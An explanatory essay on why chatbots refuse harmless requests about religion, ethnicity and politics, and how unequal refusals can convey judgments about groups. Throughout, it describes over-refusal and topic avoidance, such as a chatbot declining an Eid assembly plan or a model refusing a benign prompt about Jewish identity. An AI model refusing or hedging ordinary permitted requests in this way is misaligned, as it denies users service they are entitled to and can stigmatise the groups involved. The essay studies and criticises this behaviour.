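# Chatbot refusals on identity, religion and politics, and the judgment they convey about people

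## What refusals and topic avoidance are

A refusal is a response in which a chatbot declines all or part of a request for reasons of safety, policy or propriety. Some refusals are clearly desirable, such as refusing to write bomb instructions or pamphlets that urge violence against a minority. But chatbots also refuse harmless requests, including some about a religion, an ethnic group, a sexual identity or a political subject. If a chatbot refuses harmless requests about one group more often than harmless requests about another, users may infer that the first group, or anyone who asks about it, is dangerous or improper.

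Suppose two teachers each ask a chatbot to plan a twenty-minute assembly for ten-year-olds. Their messages are identical except that one asks for an assembly on Easter and the other for one on Eid. The teacher who asked about Easter gets a running order with a story, a song and a closing question. The other gets an apology and an offer to help with something else. This example is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in the research.

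On average, chatbots seldom refuse innocuous material. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbot models to repeat Wikipedia articles covering 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.9% for its predecessor GPT-4.1. Even when the average is this low, refusals can be much more common on a particular subject.

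### Where a refusal can arise

The crudest source of refusals is a blocklist, a list of words that trigger a block or a canned reply wherever they appear. Amazon's cloud business sells a safety kit for chatbots that lets customers block exact words or phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, once carried an encoded list of 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked out what was on it and found "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" among the entries, as NYU's *Banned* recounts. For a time, ChatGPT broke off whenever certain personal names came up. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists "David Mayer", a name that many people share, as one of them. A list that contained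 "Eid" or "Muslim" but not "Easter" would produce exactly the teachers' result, because word matching ignores the rest of the sentence.

A moderation classifier is a more flexible tool, a separate model that scores text for harm and can stop a prompt from reaching the chatbot or a reply from reaching the user. Microsoft runs both prompts and replies through such classifiers in its Azure service. Dai and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, where the user apparently sees a reply only if the language model produces one and OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag it. The chatbot could therefore write a good Eid assembly for the teacher, and the classifier could still block it.

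Classifiers learn from examples, so a word that appears often in hateful or violent text can raise the score of any sentence that contains it. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* and found that they wrongly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech. The services were also more likely to mark non-Christian content as violent or hateful, as in the Easter and Eid example. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, reports a milder form of the same problem in its error analysis. The classifier sometimes flagged conversational questions about family gatherings or romantic interest, treating the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm.

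How often this happens depends heavily on the classifier. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave the same 1,400 or so items, half harmful and half benign, to six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged about 10% and missed 54%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a benign item in which a person described coming out to their parents as hard and freeing. These are small open models, less capable than the systems most people use. The four purpose-built classifiers Hu tested raised fewer false alarms, though one missed half of the harmful items.

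Refusals can also come from the chatbot's own training. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model may also learn to associate harmless wording in those requests with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The deceit is the reason to refuse, but the training example also links "create a video" and "can you help me" to the refusal. To test this, they rewrote harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely.

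Before safety training, the model Xue and colleagues used refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When they gave 80% of the weight in training to harmless requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71%. The rate fell as the wording moved further from the original, to 45% for the loosest paraphrases. Xue and colleagues did not test religious terms, so applying their results to the Eid assembly is an inference, though a small one. If the refusal examples include many requests for abuse of Muslims and few for abuse of Christians, "Muslim" and words that often appear with it could come to trigger refusals in the same way.

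The remaining source is a business decision. Many chatbots run on a model that another company built, and the company deploying it can put subjects off limits. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains that the customer names a topic, defines it in at most 200 characters, and writes the message that users will see when the system detects it. The standard example is a bank that does not want its assistant to discuss investments. A supplier of school software might bar "religion" for similarly ordinary reasons. That rule should block requests about both assemblies, but the detector might classify Eid as religion and Easter as eggs and school holidays, so a neutrally worded rule would affect the two unequally.

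The teacher cannot tell which of these happened. Even when a refusal gives a reason, that reason is weak evidence, because the model generated it too. In the study by Dai and colleagues, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, including its refusal to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but the model had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. The source of a refusal still matters because it determines the repair. Developers can delete a word from a list in a minute, but they may need new training data to remove a trigger the model learned in training.

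### Acts, subjects and opinions

When a chatbot declines to write a leaflet arguing that Muslims should not be allowed to teach, the objection is to the act, and it would apply equally to a leaflet about Christians. In topic avoidance, the chatbot declines because of the subject a request mentions, whatever the user wants done. A chatbot that avoids Islam as a topic will decline to write the leaflet, but it will also decline to give a recipe for the Eid meal or the date of Eid. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, launched in 2016, avoided religion and politics in roughly this way.

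Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and topic avoidance is one way it happens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a standard example, "How to kill a python process", which is a routine programming question with an alarming verb. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting any refusal of a benign task, such as translation or rephrasing, however sensitive or harmful the text involved. By that definition, a chatbot over-refuses if it will not translate a threatening letter for the person who received it. That seems right for the letter, but less obviously right for a hateful pamphlet, which a translation could help spread.

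Reticence differs from refusal and topic avoidance because a reticent chatbot discusses a contested subject but withholds its own opinion. Asked whether state schools should hold religious assemblies, it would set out the main arguments without picking a side, so the user still gets the information. *LLMs and the Generation of Moderate Speech* describes this as a training goal, since developers want neutral, balanced answers on controversial topics. Reticence can still be unequal, for instance if a chatbot offers opinions on one faith's customs but not on another's.

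Refusals also come in degrees. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sort replies into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a partial refusal carries out the request but adds a disclaimer, an ethical remark or some element of refusal. In one of their examples, a model was asked for an essay against giving Canadians significant roles in technology firms, and its reply opened with a disclaimer that it was not meant to perpetuate stereotypes but went on to include them. Partial refusal of a harmless request is also a form of over-refusal. This would happen if the teacher received a complete plan for an Eid assembly with a warning that religious content may cause offence, but an Easter plan with no warning.

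Counts of full refusals are much more reliable than counts of partial ones. Khorramrouz and Levy checked their automatic sorting of responses against human judgments, using a score on which 100 is perfect agreement. The score was 98 for full refusals but only about 55 for partial refusals and for compliance, mostly because the software marked disclaimers where people saw none.

Studies also differ in how broadly they define refusal. Dai and colleagues found replies that seemed to comply with the request to repeat an article but redacted or replaced some of the text, and they left these out of their refusal rates. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people seeking mental health support from chatbots, uses a wider definition. It counts as a refusal any failure, explicit or implicit, to engage with a request in the way its context leads the user to expect.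 If the teacher who asked about Eid had received a plan for an assembly on "spring celebrations around the world", that would presumably count as a refusal under this definition, but a program searching replies for "I'm sorry" would miss it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) offers a sensible rule for such cases, which is to judge whether the model carried out the request and ignore what it said it was doing. Refusal rates from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

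### The group, the asker and the wording

Evidence on unequal refusals can concern the group a prompt mentions, the person asking, or the wording of the refusal. The assembly example concerns the group, because nobody told the chatbot anything about the teachers. It would concern the person asking if both teachers requested an assembly on Eid and only one added "I am a Muslim". It would concern wording if the chatbot declined both festivals but said "I can't help with that" for Easter and made a remark about harmful content for Eid. A model could treat people equally in one of these respects and unequally in another, so a finding about one does not apply to the others.

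To study how refusals vary with the group named or the identity of the asker, researchers mainly use paired prompts, which are identical except for that group or identity. They compare refusal rates, meaning refusals divided by all responses. A difference in refusal rates between groups on otherwise identical prompts is a refusal disparity. Khorramrouz and Levy filled 800 templates with the names of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts. They favoured short templates because longer ones tend to contain details that suit only particular groups. Perfect matching is probably impossible even with short templates. Easter and Eid, for example, differ in more than their names, so a template that reads naturally with one may read oddly with the other.

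A single pair of prompts proves little, because a chatbot may answer a prompt one day and refuse it another. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. An auditor who tried once could have concluded either that the model refuses the article or that it accepts it. The teachers' experience is therefore a reason to test many prompts, several times each, before concluding that the chatbot treats the festivals differently.

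Researchers mostly vary the asker by using personas, which are identities stated in a prompt. A persona can belong to the user ("I am a Muslim teacher") or to the model ("answer as a Muslim teacher would"), but only the user's persona bears directly on how a chatbot treats the person asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), 706 prompts received a full answer under some stated identities and a refusal under others. In one of them, the model had only to continue an encyclopedic sentence that began "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". Because the text stayed the same, the stated identity is the most likely cause, though chance variation between runs could explain some of the cases. Personas are also somewhat artificial, since real users seldom state their religion before asking for something like a lesson plan.

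The pragmatics of human refusals provides terms for describing how a refusal is worded. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* separates the core act of declining from its adjuncts, which are the apologies, hedges, explanations and offers of an alternative that surround it. Two refusals can withhold the same help but have entirely different adjuncts.

### Harmful and harmless prompts

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the prompts asked for. Every prompt in Khorramrouz and Levy's study requested something hateful. In one pair of prompts, a model declined to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but supplied them for French people, so it protected the first group and failed to protect the second. But when the prompts are harmless, such as questions about a group's assemblies, recipes or history, a high refusal rate means that people with an ordinary interest in the group get worse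 service. It may also carry stigma, a social mark that links the group to something discrediting.

How often a model refuses benign prompts does not indicate how often it produces unsafe content in response to toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates across 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of benign prompts and still gave harmful responses to 12% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

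Pooling hateful and harmless prompts can create an apparent disparity even when a model treats groups the same. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones about either of two groups. If the test set has 100 prompts per group, with 80 hateful prompts about group A and 20 about group B, the pooled refusal rate is 73% for A and 22% for B. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing each group's rate separately on toxic and benign prompts, then averaging the two with the same weights for every group. In this example, where half of all the prompts are hateful, both groups' corrected rates are 47.5%. In their own data, the correction was at most about two percentage points for the models they single out.

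Sorting prompts into harmful and harmless requires judgment. When GLiGuard's developers reviewed prompts labeled harmless that their classifier had flagged, they thought that in a fair number of cases the label was doubtful, rather than the classifier's decision. Other prompts are clearly harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas quote one whose writer calls Judaism "my heritage and my identity" and is proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B declined to respond, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory or offensive.

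## How declining a subject can convey a judgment

A teacher who asks a chatbot for help with an Eid assembly and is told "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may take the refusal as a judgment on Eid, or on people who ask about Eid. The reply mentions neither Eid nor Muslims, so the teacher has to infer the judgment from the refusal and its circumstances. Philosophers, linguists and sociologists have explained how people draw such inferences and when it is wrong to invite them. Their accounts are about people and governments, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a chatbot.

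### What listeners infer from a withheld answer

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice used "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he is doing well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but the listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison.

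In Grice's account, people normally treat a conversation as a joint effort and expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. When a speaker seems to break one of these expectations while still cooperating, the listener looks for a belief that would make the remark sensible and attributes it to the speaker. In another of Grice's examples, a letter of reference for a student applying for a philosophy post praises only the student's English and attendance. The writer knows the student, knows that the reader wants more, and has chosen to write, so the reader concludes that the writer thinks the student is no good at philosophy but does not want to say so in writing.

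The teacher could reason in much the same way. A chatbot that plans other lessons could presumably plan this one, it gave less than the teacher needed, and the only unusual thing about the request was Eid. But Grice distinguishes breaking an expectation from opting out, as people do when they say that their lips are sealed. On a strict reading of Grice, a plain refusal carries no implicature, because an implicature arises only if the listener can assume that the speaker is still cooperating, and "I can't help with that" rules this out.

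A refusal that changes the subject fits the theory better. In an example from Grice's paper, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the delightful summer weather. By pointedly ignoring the insult, the second guest implies that it should not be discussed, and perhaps that the first guest has committed a social gaffe. If a chatbot answers the request about Eid with a cheerful offer to plan an assembly on friendship, the teacher may feel that making the request was also a gaffe.

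Even then, it is unclear what the teacher should conclude. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and is told only "somewhere in the South of France". The natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, the chatbot may have little information about Eid, or it may avoid all religious topics. Its makers may fear complaints, expect people to use the topic to abuse Muslims, or regard Islam as dangerous. Grice accepts that an implicature is indeterminate when the list of possible explanations is open. He also points out that speakers can cancel an implicature. The chatbot would do so here by saying "I don't plan assemblies for any religious festival", provided that this was true and the teacher believed it.

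### How much one refusal reveals

Even if a refusal doesn't imply a judgment, it gives the user evidence about whether the chatbot's makers disapprove of the subject. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the chatbot would refuse if they disapproved, compared with how often it would refuse if they didn't.

As an invented example, suppose the teacher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot's makers consider Eid a hazardous subject. Suppose also that the chatbot refuses half of all harmless requests about Eid if they do, and 5%, through ordinary error, if they don't. Among 1,000 such chatbots, each given the request once, 200 would have makers who consider Eid hazardous, and 100 of those would refuse. Of the other 800, 40 would refuse. Since 100 of the 140 refusals come from the first group, one refusal should raise the teacher's estimate from 20% to about 71%.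 An answer would have lowered it to about 12%.

If the teacher knows that the chatbot declines every request about religion, the estimate stays at 20%, because the chatbot would have refused whatever its makers thought of Eid. However often the chatbot refuses, a refusal changes the estimate only if its likelihood depends on the makers' view of Eid.

The 5% matters as much as the 50%. If crude classifiers led chatbots to refuse 30% of harmless requests about Eid, rather than 5%, even when nobody thought the subject hazardous, a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 29%. A teacher who does not know how error-prone these classifiers can be will therefore read too much into a refusal.

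A user who has made one request and received one reply cannot directly observe whether the chatbot is selective. The teacher can compare the reply only with expectations, such as a belief that the chatbot would surely have helped with Easter. To test that belief, the teacher would have to request an Easter assembly too. The table shows how this test works when a third possibility is included, that the chatbot avoids all religion. It assumes that, for a given policy, the reply about Eid does not affect the reply about Easter.

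| Possible explanation | Before asking | After a refusal on Eid | If the chatbot then answers on Easter | If it then refuses on Easter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers think Eid hazardous (chatbot refuses 50% on Eid, 5% on Easter) | 20% | 31% | 44% | 5% |
| Chatbot avoids all religion (refuses 50% on both) | 40% | 63% | 47% | 94% |
| Neither (refuses 5% on both) | 40% | 6% | 9% | 1% |

After a chatbot refuses a request about another religion, a user can test whether it treats all faiths alike by making the same request about Easter. If it refuses again, it almost certainly avoids religion in general. If it answers, uniform avoidance is still slightly more likely than bias, because a chatbot that refuses half of all religious requests also answers the other half. Most users will never make this comparison, so some will take offence at a policy that treats every faith alike, and others will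 fail to notice one that doesn't.

The calculation also covers only the makers' opinion. To think worse of Muslims as a result, the teacher would have to trust the makers' judgment and assume that the hazard lies in Muslims themselves rather than in the people who abuse them.

### What a refusal does to the person asking

The teacher may mind the refusal without drawing any conclusion about Islam. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about "face", the self-image that a person claims in a conversation and wants others to respect. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who studied politeness, divided face into two kinds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* summarises these as positive face, the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face, the wish to act free from imposition. A refusal threatens both. The teacher expected to be treated as a professional with a reasonable task, and the reply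 disappoints that expectation and prevents the teacher from carrying out the task as planned.

The reason given for a refusal also affects who takes the blame. "I don't know enough about Eid" puts the blame on the speaker, "my guidelines don't allow religious content" puts it on an outside authority, and "this could be harmful" puts it on the teacher by making their request seem like the problem. Apologies and explanations protect the listener's face while somewhat damaging the speaker's own, whereas criticism attacks the listener's face. Even offering an alternative imposes a little, because it steers the teacher towards a task they did not choose. Researchers have since measured how often chatbots use each of these strategies.

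A person can lose face even when a chatbot gives everyone the same refusal. A teacher who asked about Easter and was told the request could be harmful would have as much reason to feel rebuked as one who asked about Eid. Loss of face therefore explains why a refusal can hurt the person who asked, but not how it could reflect on Muslims. For a Muslim teacher the two may be hard to separate, since Eid may be part of the self-image that the refusal threatens.

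### When refusals could add to stigma

Goffman also defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces its bearer "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one", a definition many later authors quote. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, worried that researchers treated stigma as something inside the person rather than a label that other people attach. On their account, stigma exists when people label a difference, link it to a negative stereotype and use it to separate "us" from "them", and when those they label lose status and suffer discrimination. All of this must happen together, and those doing the labelling must have enough power to bring it about.

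Unequal refusals could contribute to each part of this process. A chatbot that helps with a school assembly for Easter but declines to help with one for Eid marks Eid out as a different kind of festival. If it mentions safety, it links that difference to danger. It also separates Eid from ordinary school life by treating it as a sensitive subject, and the Muslim pupils may go without an assembly.

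Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment on how labels and stereotypes combine. Participants read about a person identified as a former mental patient in half of the descriptions and as a former back-pain patient in the other half. Participants who thought mental patients were dangerous tended to reject the former mental patient, but this belief did not affect how they responded to the back-pain patient. The label worked through a belief that participants already held. If refusals work similarly, a refusal about Eid would do the most damage among users who already half believe that Islam is dangerous.

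Stigma depends on the power of those who apply the label. Psychiatric patients may label some of their clinicians "pill pushers", stereotype them as cold and arrogant, and separate themselves by avoiding them. The clinicians still do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients cannot attach serious consequences to the label. A single teacher who would not discuss Eid would have similarly limited reach. A company whose chatbot served thousands of schools would have far more, especially if those schools offered no other tool.

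Still, stigma on this definition would take many refusals, alongside other treatment that conveyed a similar judgment. Link and Phelan cite research on small groups in which interruptions, nods and turns to speak produced large inequalities in influence, though participants would have struggled to name any one event that caused them. The effects of refusals might accumulate in the same way. People who expect rejection may also avoid contact, as Link and Phelan report of some former psychiatric patients. If Muslim users stopped asking questions for this reason, refusal rates would not include the questions they didn't ask.

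### Attitudes that an action expresses

Some philosophers hold that an action can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses, apart from any harm it causes. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), define expression as the way an action or statement manifests a state of mind. They distinguish it from communication, which requires intending others to recognise that state of mind. For example, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, even though she wants to hide it.

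An act can express a state of mind without anyone having it. Musicians can play sad music without feeling sad. Anderson and Pildes hold that if lawmakers denied black people the vote purely to please white constituents, the law would express contempt even if none of the lawmakers felt it.

In their view, whether an action expresses the right attitude depends on the reason for it. Staying away from one's mother in hospital is considerate if the reason is to avoid infecting her, but callous if it is to spare oneself unpleasantness. Similarly, a teacher who asks for help planning an Eid assembly might get the same refusal from two chatbots whose developers blocked the subject for different reasons. One developer might have blocked it because its model keeps getting the date of Eid wrong, which at least takes the interests of Muslim users seriously. The other might have blocked it because any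 mention of Islam brings complaints, which spares the developer unpleasantness at the expense of people who did nothing to cause it.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman adds a condition about power. She argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them. An act demeans someone if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern and respect than others, and if it comes from someone with power over them. She rejects humiliation as the test, so the teacher's hurt feelings would not settle the question. Whether a chatbot's supplier has power over the teacher depends on the setting. The supplier has some if a school lets its staff use only one chatbot, but a teacher at home can open a different one within seconds.

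### Representational harm and worse service

AI fairness researchers use the term "representational harm" for harm done by portraying a group as lesser, deviant or non-existent. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea more precise using the philosopher J. L. Austin's argument that people do things by speaking. It separates an utterance's words from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but its purpose is to request the salt, and its effects could include someone passing the salt or throwing it.

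In this framework, an output causes representational harm when its effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Corvi and colleagues define three kinds of output that do so:

- **Stereotyping** treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and implies that the trait in question makes someone an authentic member. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
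- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by setting it apart, with no implication about who is an authentic member, as in a claim that bisexual people are "messed up".
- **Erasure** disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter socially, as in a denial that bisexuality exists.

They divide these into finer patterns, two of which look relevant to refusals: stigmatising a group as immoral, dangerous or deviant, and denying fair access, as in "No [social group] allowed". But the examples are all things someone says about or to a group, and a refusal may contain no such statement.

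A refusal that warned of the dangers of Islamic content would fit the first pattern, but "I can't help with that" does not, because the wording would be the same if the teacher had asked about Easter or about making poison. A bare refusal seems closer to denial of access, since the teacher asked for something and did not get it, but it doesn't state a rule about a group, as "No Muslims allowed" does. A chatbot that quietly substitutes an assembly on "spring celebrations around the world" fits erasure best, because it replaces Eid with a general category.

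Corvi and colleagues also hold that bringing up a hierarchy is not enough to entrench it. Asking where the local gay community likes to meet does no harm by itself. To entrench a hierarchy, an utterance must also present it as right, justify it, encourage people to act on it, or try to alter it, for example by denying that a group exists. In the assembly example, the teacher brought up Eid. The chatbot's refusal might count as enforcing a hierarchy if it helped to keep a Muslim festival out of school life, but nobody could tell without knowing how the chatbot handled Easter. The framework is for assessing particular outputs, and it does not yet cover the case that matters most here, a pattern of unequal refusals across groups in which each reply looks innocuous. Corvi and colleagues believe it could be adapted to cover how outputs are distributed across groups.

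Worse service is easier to establish. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Corvi and colleagues describe this as enacting a hierarchy by distributing resources or opportunities according to it. The harm often occurs as soon as the system produces its output. The teacher who asked about Eid must write the plan unaided, even if the refusal caused no offence. The worse service affects people who ask about Eid, only some of whom are Muslims.

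### Whether a machine can convey a judgment

A chatbot's refusals could convey an opinion of Muslims even if the chatbot has none, because the real speaker is arguably the developer. Corvi and colleagues agree with sceptics that these systems have no intentions. Anderson and Pildes argue that collective agents, such as states, can be responsible for what their actions express. A company that puts Eid on a list of denied topics seems to be such an agent.

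This reply is weaker when the refusal comes from a trigger the model learned by accident. Anderson and Pildes connect expression with reasons for acting, and nobody had a reason for that refusal. It may also be unclear which company is speaking if one built the model, another the classifier and a third the school software. But once a developer knows about the problem, leaving it alone is a decision. Anderson and Pildes observe that a father who never treats his daughter's interests as reasons to help her does not love her. A company that never checked how its chatbot handled Muslim subjects, or that found a disparity and ignored it, could express indifference in much the same way.

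Even if a refusal has a speaker, that speaker may never have meant to comment on Muslims. The refusal would then carry no implicature in Grice's sense, which requires the speaker to think that the listener can work out the message. Expressive accounts could still apply, because they don't depend on intent. A law that denies black people the vote expresses contempt whatever the legislators felt. However, that law is public, and its readers share a history that makes its meaning hard to mistake. Chatbot refusals have no comparable history, and reasonable users could disagree about what one expresses. The difference in refusal rates that would give a refusal its meaning is also usually hidden until someone measures it. The expressive argument is therefore much stronger against a published rule that singles out one religion than against a small difference in refusal rates.

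The teacher may also be mistaken. The chatbot might refuse requests about Easter just as often, or some other word in the message might have set off a filter. Corvi and colleagues say the meaning of a chatbot's output lies in how people interpret it, and a wrong interpretation can still have effects. The teacher might drop the assembly or stop asking about Muslim subjects, whatever the chatbot's makers think. Link and Phelan similarly note that institutions can disadvantage a group without anyone's prejudice, as when employers, who are more often white, hire through personal recommendations from colleagues who are also more often white.

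It seems better to judge a refusal by what a reasonably informed listener would infer from it than by whatever any one listener takes from it. Otherwise, a chatbot that treats every faith alike would convey contempt for Islam to anyone who already suspected it, and the developer could prevent this only by making sure the chatbot never refused anything. What an informed listener would infer is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have tested a close human parallel, in which people avoid mentioning race.

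## Experiments on people who avoid mentioning race

Psychologists use "colour-blindness" for both the belief that people should ignore race and the habit of not mentioning it. In *Seeing Race and Seeming Racist*, Apfelbaum, Sommers and Norton (2008) studied a strategic form, where White people avoid talking about race so as not to look prejudiced. Their four experiments covered both how often people keep silent and what observers think of them for it, which makes the experiments a useful parallel to chatbots that avoid a subject.

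### A game in which race is useful

The experiments used a guessing game. One player has a photograph of a face, and the other must identify it from a set on the table by asking as few yes-or-no questions as possible. *The impact of social norms on navigating race* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a version run in Hawai‘i with 30 photographs that varied by race (Black or White), sex and background colour. A question about any of these rules out roughly half the photographs. If the features are evenly mixed, a player who asks about all three has about four photographs left, while a player who won't ask about race has seven or eight.

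The earlier paper *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that White players used race to describe people less often with a Black partner than with a White one, and that avoiding race made them communicate and perform worse. Players who avoided race also tended to make less eye contact and be less friendly. They had presumably noticed race, since White participants in a separate experiment easily sorted faces by race but understated how well they could do it.

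In the 2008 experiments, White participants with a Black partner asked about race in 57.8% of trials when nobody had set an example, 10.3% after the partner had avoided race, and 95.3% after the partner had raised it. Avoidance was most common among participants who worried about appearing biased. Much of the silence therefore seems to have reflected participants' guesses about what their partner would find acceptable, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of Black people.

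Meyers and colleagues found a similar sensitivity among 112 students in Hawai‘i. Those who went straight into the game asked about race in 75.7% of trials. Those who first watched a video of a player who never asked about race and couldn't say why asked in 35.8%. When the player in the video instead explained that "here in Hawai‘i, we don't use race because it's racist", students asked in 14.2%. This supports the finding about norms in a different population, though it isn't an exact replication. The students were Asian, and the experiment did not test how they would behave with a Black partner.

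Most players in the earlier American experiments asked about race, even with a Black partner. Vaccarino (2016), in *Inducing the use of racial labels*, puts the share at 58% to 67%, compared with 68% to 93% for those with a White partner. Silence seems to be more common when race has no obvious use. Vaccarino also reports unpublished work in which about 73% of participants left race out when describing an ambiguous encounter between a Black man and a White man. If most people leave race out, a listener can learn very little about any one of them from the omission.

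### How observers judge the silence

In Study 3 of the 2008 paper, 34 Black and 40 White observers judged people playing the game, where race was clearly relevant. Black observers ranked players who avoided race as more prejudiced when the researchers described the pair as interracial (3.77 against 3.07, where higher numbers mean more prejudice). The White observers who worried most about seeming biased instead took avoidance as a sign of less prejudice.

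People who worried more about seeming biased were therefore more likely to avoid mentioning race and to overestimate how good avoiding it looked. The same could happen at a company that makes chatbots. Staff who fear being accused of bias may think it safest for the chatbot to refuse to discuss Islam, and may misjudge how that refusal looks to Muslims.

In Study 4, race was of little use in the task, and the Black observers' judgment reversed. They rated players who avoided race as less prejudiced than players who mentioned it (2.90 against 4.11), and White observers broadly agreed. A later review by the same researchers, *Racial Color Blindness* (Apfelbaum, Norton and Sommers, 2012), reports that White people who avoid mentioning race appear more biased to Black observers than those who talk about it openly, but does not add that this depends on whether race is relevant.

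The reversal suggests that observers look for a reason behind silence, much as Grice's listeners do, rather than objecting to silence itself. If a question about race would help to win the game, a player who won't ask it must have some reason, and discomfort with race is an obvious one. If race has little to do with the task, a player needs a reason to bring it up but not to stay silent. This interpretation accounts for both results, but the rankings don't show how the observers reasoned.

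If the same is true of chatbots, silence can look prejudiced in one conversation and ordinary in another. A request for an Eid assembly is about Eid, so avoiding the subject resembles avoiding race in Study 3. A request for a lesson on fractions is closer to Study 4, because nobody would expect the lesson to mention Muslims, and a teacher might wonder why a chatbot had added a paragraph about them. If a developer responded to complaints about avoidance by making its chatbot raise religion at every opportunity, it would probably create a new problem.

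### Declining to answer at all

Players who avoid race in the guessing game still ask other questions, so they are more like a chatbot that plans an assembly on "spring celebrations" than one that refuses outright. Another set of experiments is closer to an outright refusal. In an undated manuscript, *Racial Neutrality and Racial Paralysis*, Norton, Mason and colleagues showed White students photographs of two men and asked which one had committed a violent assault. The students could choose either man or tick "I have no gut feeling".

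When both men were White, 20% of the students declined to choose. When one was White and the other Black, 48% did. When asked instead which of two people would do better at college, 16% declined for two White faces, 15% for two Black faces and 45% for one of each. This is a refusal disparity in people, measured with nearly the same method that auditors use on chatbots. It arose only when the students had to compare people of different races, so an auditor who tested one race at a time would have found almost no difference between Black and White faces.

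The reluctance was fairly easy to overcome. In a second experiment, with 60 students, 65% were willing to say whether a Black or a White man had the perfect grades. A reward of $1 for a correct answer raised this to 85%, and $5 raised it to 100%.

The researchers then asked 151 White and 145 Black Americans to rate the bias of people who made each choice, from 1 (not at all biased) to 5 (very biased).

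| What the person did | Bias rating: who will do better at college? | Bias rating: who spent time in jail for assault? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the White man | 3.16 | 2.97 |
| Chose the Black man | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Declined to choose | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Both Black and White respondents thought people who declined to choose were less biased than people who chose either man. Most respondents also declined when they were asked to choose themselves.

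People can't tell from a face whether someone has been in jail, so declining to choose was the sensible answer, and anyone who chose was guessing or relying on a stereotype. This result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that avoidance looks prejudiced to Black observers. If a chatbot were asked which of two strangers, a Muslim and a Christian, is more likely to be violent, a refusal would probably look fair for the same reason. But a teacher who wants help with an Eid assembly isn't asking the chatbot to judge anyone, so these ratings give little reason to think that a refusal would look fair to that teacher.

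The respondents also did not know how selective the refusals were. They rated people who declined to choose between a Black man and a White man, but were not told that White students mostly did choose when both men were White. Norton, Mason and colleagues point out the irony that declining only for mixed pairs is evidence of having noticed race. Respondents who knew about this difference might have given less favourable ratings.

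### Statements that race should not matter

Some people avoid discussing race by making colour-blind statements, such as that everyone is the same underneath. The doctoral dissertation *Not all beliefs against focusing on race are the same* (Chang, 2019) examined how members of racial minorities react to such statements. They judged interviewees who all made the same statement, but after different remarks from the interviewer. The interviewees seemed more prejudiced to them when the interviewer had just acknowledged the social realities of race than when the interviewer had treated race as a fixed inner essence.

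Chang's explanation is that people hear the reply as disagreeing with whatever came before it. To take an invented example, "we're all the same underneath" is a rebuke to someone who has just claimed that some races are naturally cleverer, but to someone who has just described being turned down for jobs because of their race, it sounds like a denial that this happens. Many chatbots give one canned reply to a wide range of prompts. If Chang is right, a reply like "I treat all religions equally" could reassure a user who asked whether Muslims are inferior and annoy one who asked how to deal with harassment at a mosque.

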